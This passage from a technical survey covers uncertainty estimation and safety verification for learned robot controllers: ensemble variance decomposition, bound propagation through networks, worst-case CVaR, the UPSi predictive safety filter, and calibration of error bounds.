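In the usual kind of ensemble, each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². With M networks and an average prediction μ̄, the total variance is

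(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The total variance of an ensemble's prediction is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of the variances that the networks predict, and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance between the networks' mean predictions, and counts as epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict that a wall is 24.6, 24.8, 25.0, 25.2 and 25.4 m away, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the aleatoric part is 0.25 m² and the epistemic part is 0.08 m². The total standard deviation is the square root of their sum, about 0.57 m.

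*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the second term by noting that networks converge to the same predictions where they have training data and diverge elsewhere. *CAPSULE* (2026) and *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) use ensembles of this kind in barrier-based controllers.

The arithmetic is exact, but the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are less precise. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that two networks can predict the same mean and variance and still disagree. For example, one network might predict an obstacle at either 10 m or 20 m while another predicts it around 15 m. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the label depends on the modelling assumptions. Disagreement is epistemic if the ensemble represents uncertainty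 about which network is right, but aleatoric if the ensemble is treated as a single predictor. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the disagreement mostly reflects randomness in training, such as the networks' different starting weights, rather than how much the result would change with a different sample of data.

An ensemble's spread can be tested as a description of the error only after someone interprets it, either as a standard deviation or, in a weaker claim, as a ranking of which predictions are likely to be worse. Testing either interpretation requires recorded errors, and one can fail while the other holds.

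Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both on a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so the ranking was good. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation as measured by the disagreement, against 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. Even one step ahead the figure was 16%. The five networks share most of their structure, and 89% of each one's parameters are identical to the others', which limits how far they can disagree. (Fully separate networks can agree and be wrong too.)

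The aleatoric term failed for a different reason. Training minimised the squared error of a random sample from each network's predicted Gaussian. On average, this error is (μ − y)² + σ², where y is the true value, so it is smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the data. The usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, is ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), which penalises a σ that is too small for the errors. Singh found that, on synthetic data with known noise, the squared-error loss gave a σ 22 times too small, while the negative log-likelihood recovered the correct level.

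### The range finder in four descriptions

The table uses the range finder to show what each description misses. It assumes that the car stands still and takes 100 readings, and that the ensemble learned from many cars, each with its own sensor.

| Description | Fresh noise | Constant offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval of ±1 m for each reading | Correct; possible distances narrow to about 4 cm | Correct; possible distances still span 2 m |
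| Independent Gaussian errors | States a typical error of 6 cm, which is correct | States 6 cm when the typical error is 58 cm |
| Set of mean-zero, independent distributions | Contains the true distribution | Does not contain it |
| Ensemble that sees one reading at a time | Predicts 58 cm of noise, with little disagreement | Gives the same output |

The interval is the only representation that stays correct for both sensors without modification. The computer keeps only the distances consistent with every reading. Readings with fresh noise scatter, so each one rules out more distances, but an offset makes all 100 readings identical, so the later ones rule out nothing new. The interval can overstate the error in speed, though. When speed is calculated from two readings a tenth of a second apart, the interval allows for an error of up to 20 m/s, even if the offset cancels completely.

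The ensemble treats the two sensors alike because differences between cars look exactly like noise when it receives one reading at a time. If all its training data came from a single car, it would learn to subtract that car's offset, and both variance terms would be small. The correction and the small variances would be right until a repair changed the offset.

Any of the four representations can distinguish a fixed offset from noise that is new at each step if it describes the whole sequence of errors instead of one error at a time. A zonotope can use the same coefficient at every step. A distribution can include the offset as an extra unknown, as many navigation filters do for the biases of their motion sensors, and an ambiguity set can contain distributions with different means. An ensemble can use networks with a memory of past readings. In each case the designer has to suspect an offset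 in advance. The designer can then check for one by taking readings of a stationary wall, which scatter if the noise is new each time and repeat if the error is an offset.

*Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang, 2026) reports a simulation close to this test. A four-legged robot estimated its position partly from a learned velocity sensor, a network that infers velocity from joint measurements. The velocity error was independent Gaussian noise in one condition, and in the other it had a bias that differed between runs but persisted throughout each run. A standard Kalman filter assumed independent Gaussian errors in both conditions.

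Dividing the squared position error by the filter's reported variance tests whether that variance is accurate. In three dimensions, the result should average 3. The Kalman filter scored 3.1 when the noise was drawn afresh each time and 99.9 when the bias persisted, so its reported variance was far too small in the second case.

Their alternative is to specify only that the error lies in a given box with probability at least γ. This amounts to the set of all distributions that put at least γ of their probability in the box. The filter corrects its estimate only if that estimate gives the box a probability below γ, so repeated readings with the same bias do not keep making the filter more confident. For values of γ from 0.70 to 0.95, its scores were between 2.5 and 4.9 with fresh noise and between 1.9 and 4.0 with a bias.

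However, the new filter's typical position error was larger than the Kalman filter's: at least 0.85 m against 0.61 m with fresh noise, and at least 2.60 m against 2.33 m with a bias. On ten recordings from a real robot, with boxes set by conformal prediction, the new filter had the smaller position error in seven. It cut the error from 46 m to 7 m on one difficult route and from 41 m to 3 m on another.

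*TRIAGE* (2026) represents a robot's uncertainty with two detectors, one for unusual observations and one for motion that a dynamics model fails to predict. Their outputs were almost uncorrelated (0.048 over 21,324 detections). The paper labels the first output aleatoric and the second epistemic. But uncertainty about a constant sensor offset is epistemic, and a new offset would trigger the first detector, if it triggered either.

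### Which estimator to use in a safety filter

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, compared ways of estimating uncertainty for controllers that use barrier functions. They first trained networks to fit a curve from 513 noisy samples, with no samples in the middle or at either end. The two metrics are calibration error, which is the root-mean-square difference between stated and observed coverage across all coverage levels, and log loss, which penalises both overconfidence and needlessly wide predictions. Lower is better for both. "Near" and "away" refer to the regions with and without training data.

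| Estimator | Calibration error, near | Calibration error, away | Log loss, near | Log loss, away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.818 | 10.017 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.386 | 0.263 | 1.490 | 2.623 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 | 2.785 | 12.212 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 | 2.228 | 1.393 |
| Learned variance | 0.114 | 0.261 | 0.205 | 1.789 |
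| Direct error estimator | 0.067 | 0.238 | 0.305 | 5.431 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.185 | 0.898 |

The first four methods measure how much predictions vary between plausible networks. For example, Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different units switched off at random, and an anchored ensemble keeps its networks different by pulling each one's weights towards a separate set of random values. A network with learned variance predicts its own noise, while a direct error estimator is a second network trained on the errors of the first.

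Ataei and Dhiman conclude that methods based on variance between networks are accurate only away from the training data, and direct methods only near it. Their results support the claim about direct methods better than the claim about variance-based ones. Plain ensembles and dropout did badly in both regions, and the direct estimator had a lower calibration error away from the data than every variance-based method except the anchored ensemble. The variance-based methods fail near the data because they supply only the disagreement term of the variance formula, which shrinks as data accumulate, while the noise does not.

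DADEE includes the missing term. It trains an anchored ensemble and a second network that predicts the ensemble's squared errors, then adds the two variances. The second network learns from errors on the ensemble's training data, so it could underestimate errors on new data if the ensemble overfits. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that becomes slow with large datasets, did about as well as DADEE on log loss.

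They then simulated a wheeled robot that circled a couch without hitting it or the walls, learning its own dynamics as it drove. Its safety filter required the barrier condition to hold with probability p, so the condition's expected value had to exceed a small margin by a multiple of its standard deviation. At p = 0.9, the conditions failed on 0.3% of the relevant steps with DADEE, 0.4% with the anchored ensemble, 0.9% with the direct estimator and 3.7% with dropout, all far below the permitted 10%. At p = 0.6 and 0.7, the anchored ensemble did slightly better than DADEE.

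At p = 0.5 the multiple is zero, so the variance does not affect the filter. Yet the failure rate was 4.4% with DADEE and 21.7% with the direct estimator, compared with 24.2% for a controller that ignored uncertainty. Something other than the uncertainty estimates must explain those differences, perhaps better average predictions from the ensembles or luck. The filter also rescaled the uncertainty whenever no command could satisfy the condition, even after retraining. The robot knew its exact state throughout, so the experiment covers errors in the dynamics model but not in the sensors.

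*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) later compared seven estimators for deciding whether a robot should act or defer, including dropout, a three-network ensemble and simple scores from a single network, and found that the choice hardly mattered. On a dataset of first-person video, their rank correlations were all between about 0.26 and 0.30. Dropout led to the same decision as the simplest score at least 97.8% of the time, and in a test where the robot acted on 40% of occasions, four of the estimators gave very similar collision rates. This is consistent with Ataei and Dhiman, because a robot that defers on its least certain cases needs only a good ranking. A barrier condition multiplies the standard deviation by a fixed number, so it also needs the right scale, which Singh found missing.

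### Policies that take uncertainty as an input

A designer can give the uncertainty estimate to the policy and let training determine how to use it, instead of building an allowance into a safety filter. *Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2024) applies this approach to a robot arm that pushes a box to a target. The arm often blocks its camera's view and must then infer the box's position from the forces it senses.

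Their estimator is a network with memory, trained on 750,000 simulated pushes. The simulated sensors had fresh noise at every step and an offset that stayed fixed for the whole push. The network predicts the box's position and an aleatoric variance, and 50 runs with dropout provide the epistemic uncertainty. The policy receives the estimated position and the total uncertainty.

The policy that received the estimator's uncertainty as an input succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts, compared with 92% for a policy that used the same estimator without that input. Training the estimator with a plain squared-error loss and no dropout cut success to 64%, so modelling uncertainty helped mostly by improving the position estimate. The researchers suggest that the policy without the uncertainty input learned from experience to recognise when the estimator was unreliable.

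The policy with the uncertainty input also turned the box more gradually and often moved to another side of it, which gave the estimator new information about the box's position. It changed sides 4.2 times per attempt on average, against 2.7 for a policy that was always given the true position. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra input, because the second policy never had its view blocked and did not need to gather information. On the real robot, the first policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with ordinary occlusions and in 7 of 10 when people kept the box hidden throughout.

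Training did not ensure that the uncertainty estimate was calibrated. The likelihood loss pushed the aleatoric part to match the errors in the training data, but the dropout part depended on a dropout rate chosen in advance. The policy's reward had no term for uncertainty, and Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues did not measure the estimate's accuracy. A policy trained this way may not need a calibrated estimate, as long as the relation between the estimate and the real error stays the same. If every estimate were half as large as it should be, the policy could learn to react twice as strongly.

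A policy that takes uncertainty as an input can stop working if the scale of that uncertainty changes after training. In *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2019) trained a wheeled robot to navigate with a laser scanner and a predicted uncertainty for each part of the scan. When they blocked part of the scanner's view, the robot collided less often than one without the uncertainty input, though it got stuck more often with only 60° of view left. They also doubled the uncertainty values fed to the trained policy. The robot then gave an oncoming obstacle more room, but it hesitated repeatedly in front of a narrow corridor it could otherwise pass through, and never went in.

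## Carrying uncertainty through the policy and around the loop

A description of sensor error applies to a single reading. To calculate a safety margin, the designer also needs to know how the error affects the command, the next state and every state after that. These calculations work on whole sets or distributions, and nearly all of them are approximate. The margin is conservative if the approximation makes the set of possible states too large, and overconfident if it makes the set too small.

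### Intervals through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. The computer starts with the range of the reading. At each weighted sum, it finds the largest possible result by combining the upper limits of inputs that have positive weights with the lower limits of inputs that have negative weights. Swapping the limits gives the smallest possible result. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the computer can apply it to each limit separately. Repeating these steps for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

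A network with two neurons shows how loose the limits can be. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for a reading x between 0 and 1. In the first neuron, x + 1 lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the second, x lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves that unchanged too. The difference is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so the method returns [0, 2]. But f(x) is exactly 1 for every x in the range, because (x + 1) − x = 1. To get 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

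When a variable appears several times in a calculation, bounding methods treat each appearance as a separate variable. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. The way a formula is written can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds. In one example, they needed to show that an expression is never positive, which would prove that the trajectories of a controlled system converge. They put the same ranges into two algebraically equivalent forms of the expression. Multiplying out the brackets gave [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values, while adding terms before multiplying by their common factor gave [−5, 0], which shows that the expression is never positive.

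Loose intervals matter less if the policy chooses from a short list of actions. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that picks a radio's channel, power and modulation from measurements of jamming power that are wrong by up to a known amount. The network predicts a value for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. The method narrows the range each prediction can take under that error until the best action's range no longer overlaps the others, so no error within the limit can change the choice. In simulations, the policy's performance stayed completely stable within that limit.

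### Keeping track of dependence

Linear bounds enclose each neuron's output between two straight-line functions of its input, rather than between two fixed limits. If a ReLU's input z is never negative, the output is exactly z. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the output lies on or below the straight line joining (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. A widely used method called CROWN works backwards from the network's output, replacing each neuron with its lines until the bounds are in terms of the original reading. For x between 0 and 1, CROWN bounds f by (x + 1) − x, which cancels to 1.

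Zonotopes track dependence by giving each source of error its own coefficient. If x lies between −1 and 1, it can be written as a single coefficient ξ with that range, and the first neuron's output is ξ + 1. The second neuron's input can have either sign, so the zonotope encloses its output as 0.5ξ + 0.25 + 0.25ε, where ε is a new coefficient between −1 and 1 that covers the bend in the ReLU. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0.75 + 0.5ξ − 0.25ε, which ranges from 0 to 1.5.

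| Method | f(x) for x in [0, 1] | f(x) for x in [−1, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotope | 1 | [0, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| True range | 1 | [0, 1] |

Both methods take more computation than intervals. A zonotope gains a coefficient for every neuron whose input can have either sign, and a large network has thousands of such neurons. CROWN needs a range for each neuron before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward pass for each layer. The choice of α also affects the result, as the table shows, and the best α varies from neuron to neuron.

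Taylor models also keep nonlinear terms. They represent a quantity as a polynomial in the original variables plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. When x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x² a range of [−1, 1]. Substituting x = 0.5 + t gives 0.25 − t², with t between −0.5 and 0.5, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, [0, 0.25]. The drawback is that the polynomials can have many terms. For a drone with 12 state variables, a full quadratic has 91 coefficients for each output, and a full cubic has 455.

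*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) applies Taylor models to dynamics with known equations and CROWN to neural networks, using each method where it works best. Its Taylor models contain only linear terms and, optionally, linear terms multiplied by time, so storage grows with the square of the number of state variables. A Taylor model with only linear terms is equivalent to a pair of parallel linear bounds, so the two methods can exchange results without converting them to intervals.

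### Distributions and samples

Linearisation takes the least computation of any way to carry a distribution through a network. It treats the network as linear near the mean reading. The mean passes through the network as usual, and the covariance Σ becomes JΣJᵀ, where J is the matrix of the network's slopes at the mean. This works well if the slopes barely change over the range of likely errors, but a ReLU's slope changes abruptly at zero. If a neuron's mean input is just below zero, the slope there is zero, so linearisation gives the output zero variance, however widely the input varies.

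Moment matching calculates the mean and variance of each neuron's output, then treats that output as Gaussian in the next layer. For a ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the output's mean is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of a standard Gaussian. With m = 0 and s = 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Both numbers are exact, but the Gaussian shape is wrong. Half of the true outputs are exactly zero, whereas the matched Gaussian puts a quarter of its probability below zero, where no output can be. The error in the upper tail is worse for safety. The true output exceeds 2 on 2.3% of occasions, and the matched Gaussian predicts 0.3%.

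The dependency problem affects distributions too. Suppose the reading in the two-neuron network has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each neuron's output then also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the computer stores only the variances, it treats the two outputs as independent and gives their difference a standard deviation of 0.14, although the true value is practically zero. Storing the covariance of every pair of neurons solves this, but the storage required grows with the square of the layer's width.

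Sampling avoids these approximations. The computer draws an error at random, runs the real network on the faulty reading, and repeats. Each run uses one value of x throughout, which preserves all dependence. If none of N independent runs fails, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so 100,000 runs without a failure imply a rate below 0.003%. That rate applies only to the distribution the errors were drawn from, and the runs don't test whether that distribution is right. Sampling also cannot prove that a set contains every possible outcome, because the worst combination of errors may never be drawn.

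### The worst distribution with a given mean and covariance

If the error is described by a set of distributions, the designer needs a bound that holds for all of them. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, uses conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. The worst-case CVaR is the highest value that any distribution with a given mean and covariance can produce:

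min over β of { β + (1/ε) × max over distributions of E[max(L − β, 0)] },

where L is the loss, arranged so that positive values are unsafe.

If the loss is the square of an error with mean zero and variance σ², the formula gives σ²/ε. At ε = 5% that is 20σ², the square of an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. In the distribution that reaches this value, the error is exactly zero 95% of the time and about 4.5 standard deviations, in either direction, the other 5%. For the range finder with a typical error of 58 cm, the bound is 2.6 m, although that sensor is never wrong by more than 1 m. The method can't use the 1 m limit because the mean and variance don't include it.

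The analysis of the network itself uses no probability. A ReLU with input z and output y always satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Convex optimisation is used to search for a proof, combining these facts for all neurons together, that the loss at the output never exceeds a chosen loss at the input. If one is found, the worst-case CVaR at the output cannot exceed the one at the input, which is easy to calculate. The matrix in this optimisation has a row for every neuron, which limits the size of network the method can handle.

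Kishida tested the method on one step of a control loop with two state variables and a policy with three hidden neurons. The samples came from uniform, Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions with the same mean and covariance, and some of the heavy-tailed samples fell outside the calculated bounds. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average of the worst cases. In this example, the bounds matched those of an older method based on Chebyshev's inequality, but the new method can also handle sets that are not ellipsoids.

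A test on a network that recognises handwritten digits shows how little the mean and covariance reveal about the tail. The margin here is the score for the correct digit minus the highest score for any other. Kishida drew inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance. For five of them, the average margin over the worst 20% of samples was between 3.8 and 6.5. For Student's t-distribution it was −0.09, and the network misread 5.7% of the samples. (The safety condition compares the correct digit with each rival separately, so a slightly negative average against the strongest rival does not refute it.)

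To follow a loop for several steps, a designer could combine the errors at all those steps into one long vector. Its covariance matrix would then need entries for the covariance between the error at one step and the error at the next. Setting those entries to zero assumes that the errors are uncorrelated.

### A loop with one number

Let x be a system's distance from its target, and let the policy try to halve it at every step:

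x⁺ = x + u, u = −0.5(x + e), |e| ≤ 0.1.

Here e is the sensor error and x⁺ is the next state. If |x| ≤ 1 at the start, the command u lies between −0.55 and 0.55. If the computer treats x and u as unrelated, it adds their limits and gets a bound of |x⁺| ≤ 1.55. But u depends on x. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e, so the true bound is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

The gap widens with every step because each bound is the starting point for the next. The true bound b becomes 0.5b + 0.05 and shrinks towards 0.1, while the carelessly computed bound becomes 1.5b + 0.05 and grows without limit.

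| Step | Bound with x and u unrelated | True bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 0.10 |

The careless bound is still valid, since the state does stay within 63.3, but it does not account for the effect of feedback. A designer who relied on it would therefore reject a controller that works.

Actuator errors fit into the same equation. If the delivered command can differ from u by up to 0.02 in either direction, the long-run bound rises from 0.1 to 0.14, because each step adds a new error before the loop has removed the old ones. With a gain error, where the actuator delivers only 85% of each command, the policy approaches its target more slowly. The bound after the first step is 0.62 instead of 0.55, but it still shrinks towards 0.1.

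We can replace the limit on e with a distribution that has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If each reading has an independent error, the variance v of x settles where v = 0.25v + 0.25 × 0.05². This gives x a long-run standard deviation of 0.029, which is smaller than that of e because the loop partly averages the errors out. If the error is instead drawn once and held, as with a sensor offset, x settles at −e, and its standard deviation across many such systems is 0.05. Most real errors fall between these extremes. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of x is 0.047, close to that for a constant offset.

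The errors of single readings have the same distribution in all three cases, but the risk differs greatly. If the errors are Gaussian, x is more than 0.1 from its target 0.05% of the time when they are independent and 4.6% of the time when they are held, about 85 times as often. With independent errors, every machine occasionally goes beyond 0.1, whereas with held errors 4.6% of the machines stay there permanently and the rest never go there once they have settled.

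If the simulator draws fresh noise at each step, simulating more runs does not help, because it only reproduces the figure of 0.029 more precisely. The Kalman filter on the four-legged robot also treated errors as independent between steps, so its reported variance was far too small when its velocity sensor had a persistent bias. The worst-case bound of 0.1 does not require independence, because it holds for any sequence of errors within the limit of 0.1, including a constant one.

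### Loops with many state variables

With more than one state variable, a computer loses information each time it replaces a set with the smallest upright box around it. Suppose a system only rotates its state, by 45° at each step, and the starting set is an upright square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 41% wider than the original. Rotating that box and boxing the result adds another 41% to the width. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the calculated box is 16 times as wide.

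One remedy is to bound several steps at once instead of enclosing the set of possible states in a box after each step. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) treat an entire run as one calculation, from the starting state and disturbances to the final state, and apply linear bounds to all of it. This gives tighter sets than working step by step but takes more computation. They write that such proofs work only for controllers with a few hundred neurons, whereas the motion planners they wanted to make safe can have millions. They therefore used the large planner to produce a fixed path and verified a controller with at most 100 neurons that follows it.

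Shen and Chou work step by step but carry their linear description from one step to the next. Earlier tools with the same two ingredients converted the set to intervals when passing it between the dynamics and the network. In a ten-step test that used an untrained network with random weights as the dynamics model, Shen and Chou's bounds were slightly looser than those from CROWN applied to all steps jointly, but the calculation was about 100 times faster. For a quadrotor with known equations, an interval-based tool was slightly faster than theirs but returned infinite bounds in up to 95% of cases.

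They also compared their sets with those reached by 100,000 simulated samples. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, followed for 100 steps, the calculated set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled one in the position variables. It took 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the samples. The bounds were looser for a robot arm with ten joints, where the calculated range for the position of the tip was 1.8 times the sampled range in one direction and almost twice in the other. Dividing the starting set into 512 pieces and bounding each separately reduced these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4. Samples never reach the whole true set, so these ratios overstate the real excess.

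Longer runs remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended a test of a quadrotor with a learned controller to five times its usual length, the median volume of the calculated set was 18.6 times that of the sampled set. That median excludes the 42% of long runs that had infinite bounds. Dividing up the starting angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24%.

The method's treatment of sensor errors is limited because it represents an error only as a box around the starting state, then assumes the controller receives the true state at each step. In the scalar loop, this would amount to dropping e after the first step, so the calculated bound would shrink to zero instead of 0.1. If part of the dynamics is learned, the guarantee applies only to the learned model. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error, for example from conformal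 prediction.

### UPSi

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these elements in UPSi, a filter designed to keep a policy safe while the policy is still learning. Before each action, UPSi predicts the set of states the system could reach at each of the next N steps. It then looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed. Every predicted set must satisfy the safety constraints, and the last must lie in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

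The predictions come from an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state and a noise variance. Earlier filters of this kind mostly relied on hand-built physical models or on Gaussian processes. UPSi assumes that the real system follows

s⁺ = μ(s, a) + L(s, a)w, with ‖w‖² ≤ ε,

where s is the state, a is the action, μ gives the average motion and L scales a bounded noise w. Random actuator errors can enter through the noise term. (This ε is a limit on squared noise and has nothing to do with the level ε in CVaR.)

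#### The certain set

UPSi separates the ensemble's noise estimate from the disagreement between its networks, and the two have different uses. The noise estimate determines how fast the predicted sets grow. Disagreement determines where the filter may plan at all. For each state and action, the filter calculates

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

averaged over the state variables. The ratio is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they diverge. The certain set contains all states and actions for which it is at least a threshold ξ, and every plan has to stay inside. This stops the filter from choosing a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong there.

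The five networks that predicted a wall between 24.6 and 25.4 m away had a noise variance of 0.25 m² and a disagreement variance of 0.08 m². The ratio of noise variance to total variance is 0.76, which would pass the threshold of 0.7 that Frauenknecht and colleagues used in one experiment but fail the threshold of 0.9 they used in two others. With a noise variance of 4 m², the same disagreement would give a ratio of 0.98 and pass in all three experiments. An ensemble that overestimates the noise therefore makes the test easier to pass, although it also widens the predicted sets.

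#### The tube and its linearisation term

The predicted sets form a tube around the planned path. Each set is an ellipsoid, described by a matrix P. The calculation starts from a single point (P = 0) and repeats three operations at each step.

1. It pushes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics, which gives FPFᵀ. The matrix F includes the effect of a feedback controller K that steers the system back towards the planned path.
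2. It adds an ellipsoid for the new noise and encloses the sum in a larger ellipsoid, Q.
3. It enlarges Q by the greatest error that the linear approximation could have caused.

With one state variable, the second operation adds the radii of the two ellipsoids, as the true bound in the scalar loop does. It covers noise that pushes in the same direction at every step, so it does not rely on the noise being independent from one step to the next.

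The third operation is needed because a linear approximation ignores curvature. If μ(x) = x²/2 and the planned state is 0, the slope there is zero, so the approximation sends every nearby state to 0. In reality, a state 0.2 away lands at 0.02. A tube without a correction would have no width at all and would miss it. UPSi limits this error by

e_max = (ℓ₁/2)(r + r_K)² + ℓ₂ √ε √(r² + r_K²),

where r is the largest radius of the current ellipsoid, r_K is the largest correction the feedback controller makes within it, ℓ₁ limits how fast the slopes of μ change, and ℓ₂ limits how fast the noise scale changes. In the example ℓ₁ is 1 and there is no feedback or noise, so e_max is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, exactly the error that occurs. The first term grows with the square of the tube's width, so a wide tube widens faster still. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube with this correction contains every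 state the system can reach.

#### What the proof assumes

Three assumptions support the containment proof:

- Inside the certain set, the networks never predict less noise than there is.
- Inside the certain set, the model's average prediction has negligible bias.
- The dynamics are smooth, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and a similar constant for the certainty ratio exist. To calculate the tube, the designer has to know ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and the noise limit ε.

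The proof that the filter will always find a safe plan also requires a safe initial controller, a model that only improves with data, a terminal set in which the tube stops growing, and tubes that do not widen when the filter replans.

The first two assumptions are the hardest to check. The ensemble that predicted the motion of a four-legged robot would probably have violated the first assumption, because its training method pushed the predicted noise towards zero. The second depends on the certain set, which detects bias only when the networks disagree, so it can miss a bias they all share. Detecting a shared bias would require an outside test on recorded errors.

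Starting the filter at P = 0 also assumes that the present state is known exactly, so the proof does not cover sensor error. Starting from an ellipsoid of possible states would only partly fix this, because the feedback controller K would still calculate its corrections from inaccurate readings, and the tube would need an extra term for that at each step.

#### The Cartpole check and the benchmarks

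Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the full tube on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 simulated runs, used the correct values of ε, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ in the calculation, and assumed that the model stayed inside its certain set. They then simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and the tube contained all of them.

They describe this as verifying the theorem, but the test is limited to one starting state and one planned sequence of actions, and it uses constants that a designer would rarely know. The simulator also drew its noise at random, so a long run of errors in the worst direction would almost never occur. This may explain why a simpler tube, which omits the linearisation term and adds variances at each step instead of radii, also matched the simulated trajectories well. Adding variances is correct only for independent noise.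 In the scalar loop, it would make the long-run tube 42% narrower than the worst-case one, which is too narrow for an error that persists.

The benchmark experiments used the simpler tube and left out the feedback controller. They required only the planned path to stay in the certain set, let the solver violate constraints at a heavy penalty, and estimated the terminal set from samples. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. They compared their filter with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certain set, and with two learning algorithms that had no filter. They ran each method with eight random seeds on each task.

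UPSi accumulated fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC on all three tasks, with the larger improvements on Cartpole and the drone, and its policies performed about as well as the others. The paper plots the violations without giving counts. It does report how often the solver found no acceptable plan:

| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
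| Nominal probability inside UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps with no plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| UPSi's computing time per action | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

The tube sizes came from a search for settings that worked well. For the drone, the chosen tube nominally contains the state only 40% of the time, so the benchmark results are not evidence that the tube contains every reachable state. They suggest that planning ahead and staying where the model is reliable reduce violations even with a rough tube.

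When the solver finds no plan, the filter follows the last plan found, and once that plan runs out, it passes the policy's action through unchecked. In evaluation, UPSi altered between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, although each change was the smallest the solver could find. The filter takes 10 seconds or more per action, far too slow to fly a real drone, and Frauenknecht and colleagues name speed as one of the main limitations.

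## What it means for an error bound to be calibrated

UPSi assumes that its networks never underestimate the noise. To check this, a designer has to compare the networks' predictions with recorded errors. Calibration corrects any mismatch, but the term means different things for forecasts and for error bounds.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a car staying on the road today. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the car stays on the road on 70% of the days when the forecast probability is 70%. With an error bound, the designer chooses the probability, say 90%, and the method supplies a bound, such as 1.2 m, that should contain the error 90% of the time. Coverage is the probability that the error actually falls within the bound. Coverage of 90% does not mean the car has a 90% chance of staying on the road, because a car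 that brakes early may stay on the road even when the error exceeds the bound.

### Calibrated forecasts

A reliability diagram shows whether forecasts are calibrated. It groups similar forecasts into bins and plots the fraction of safe outcomes in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that safe outcomes were less frequent than forecast.

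The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) |fⱼ − pⱼ|,

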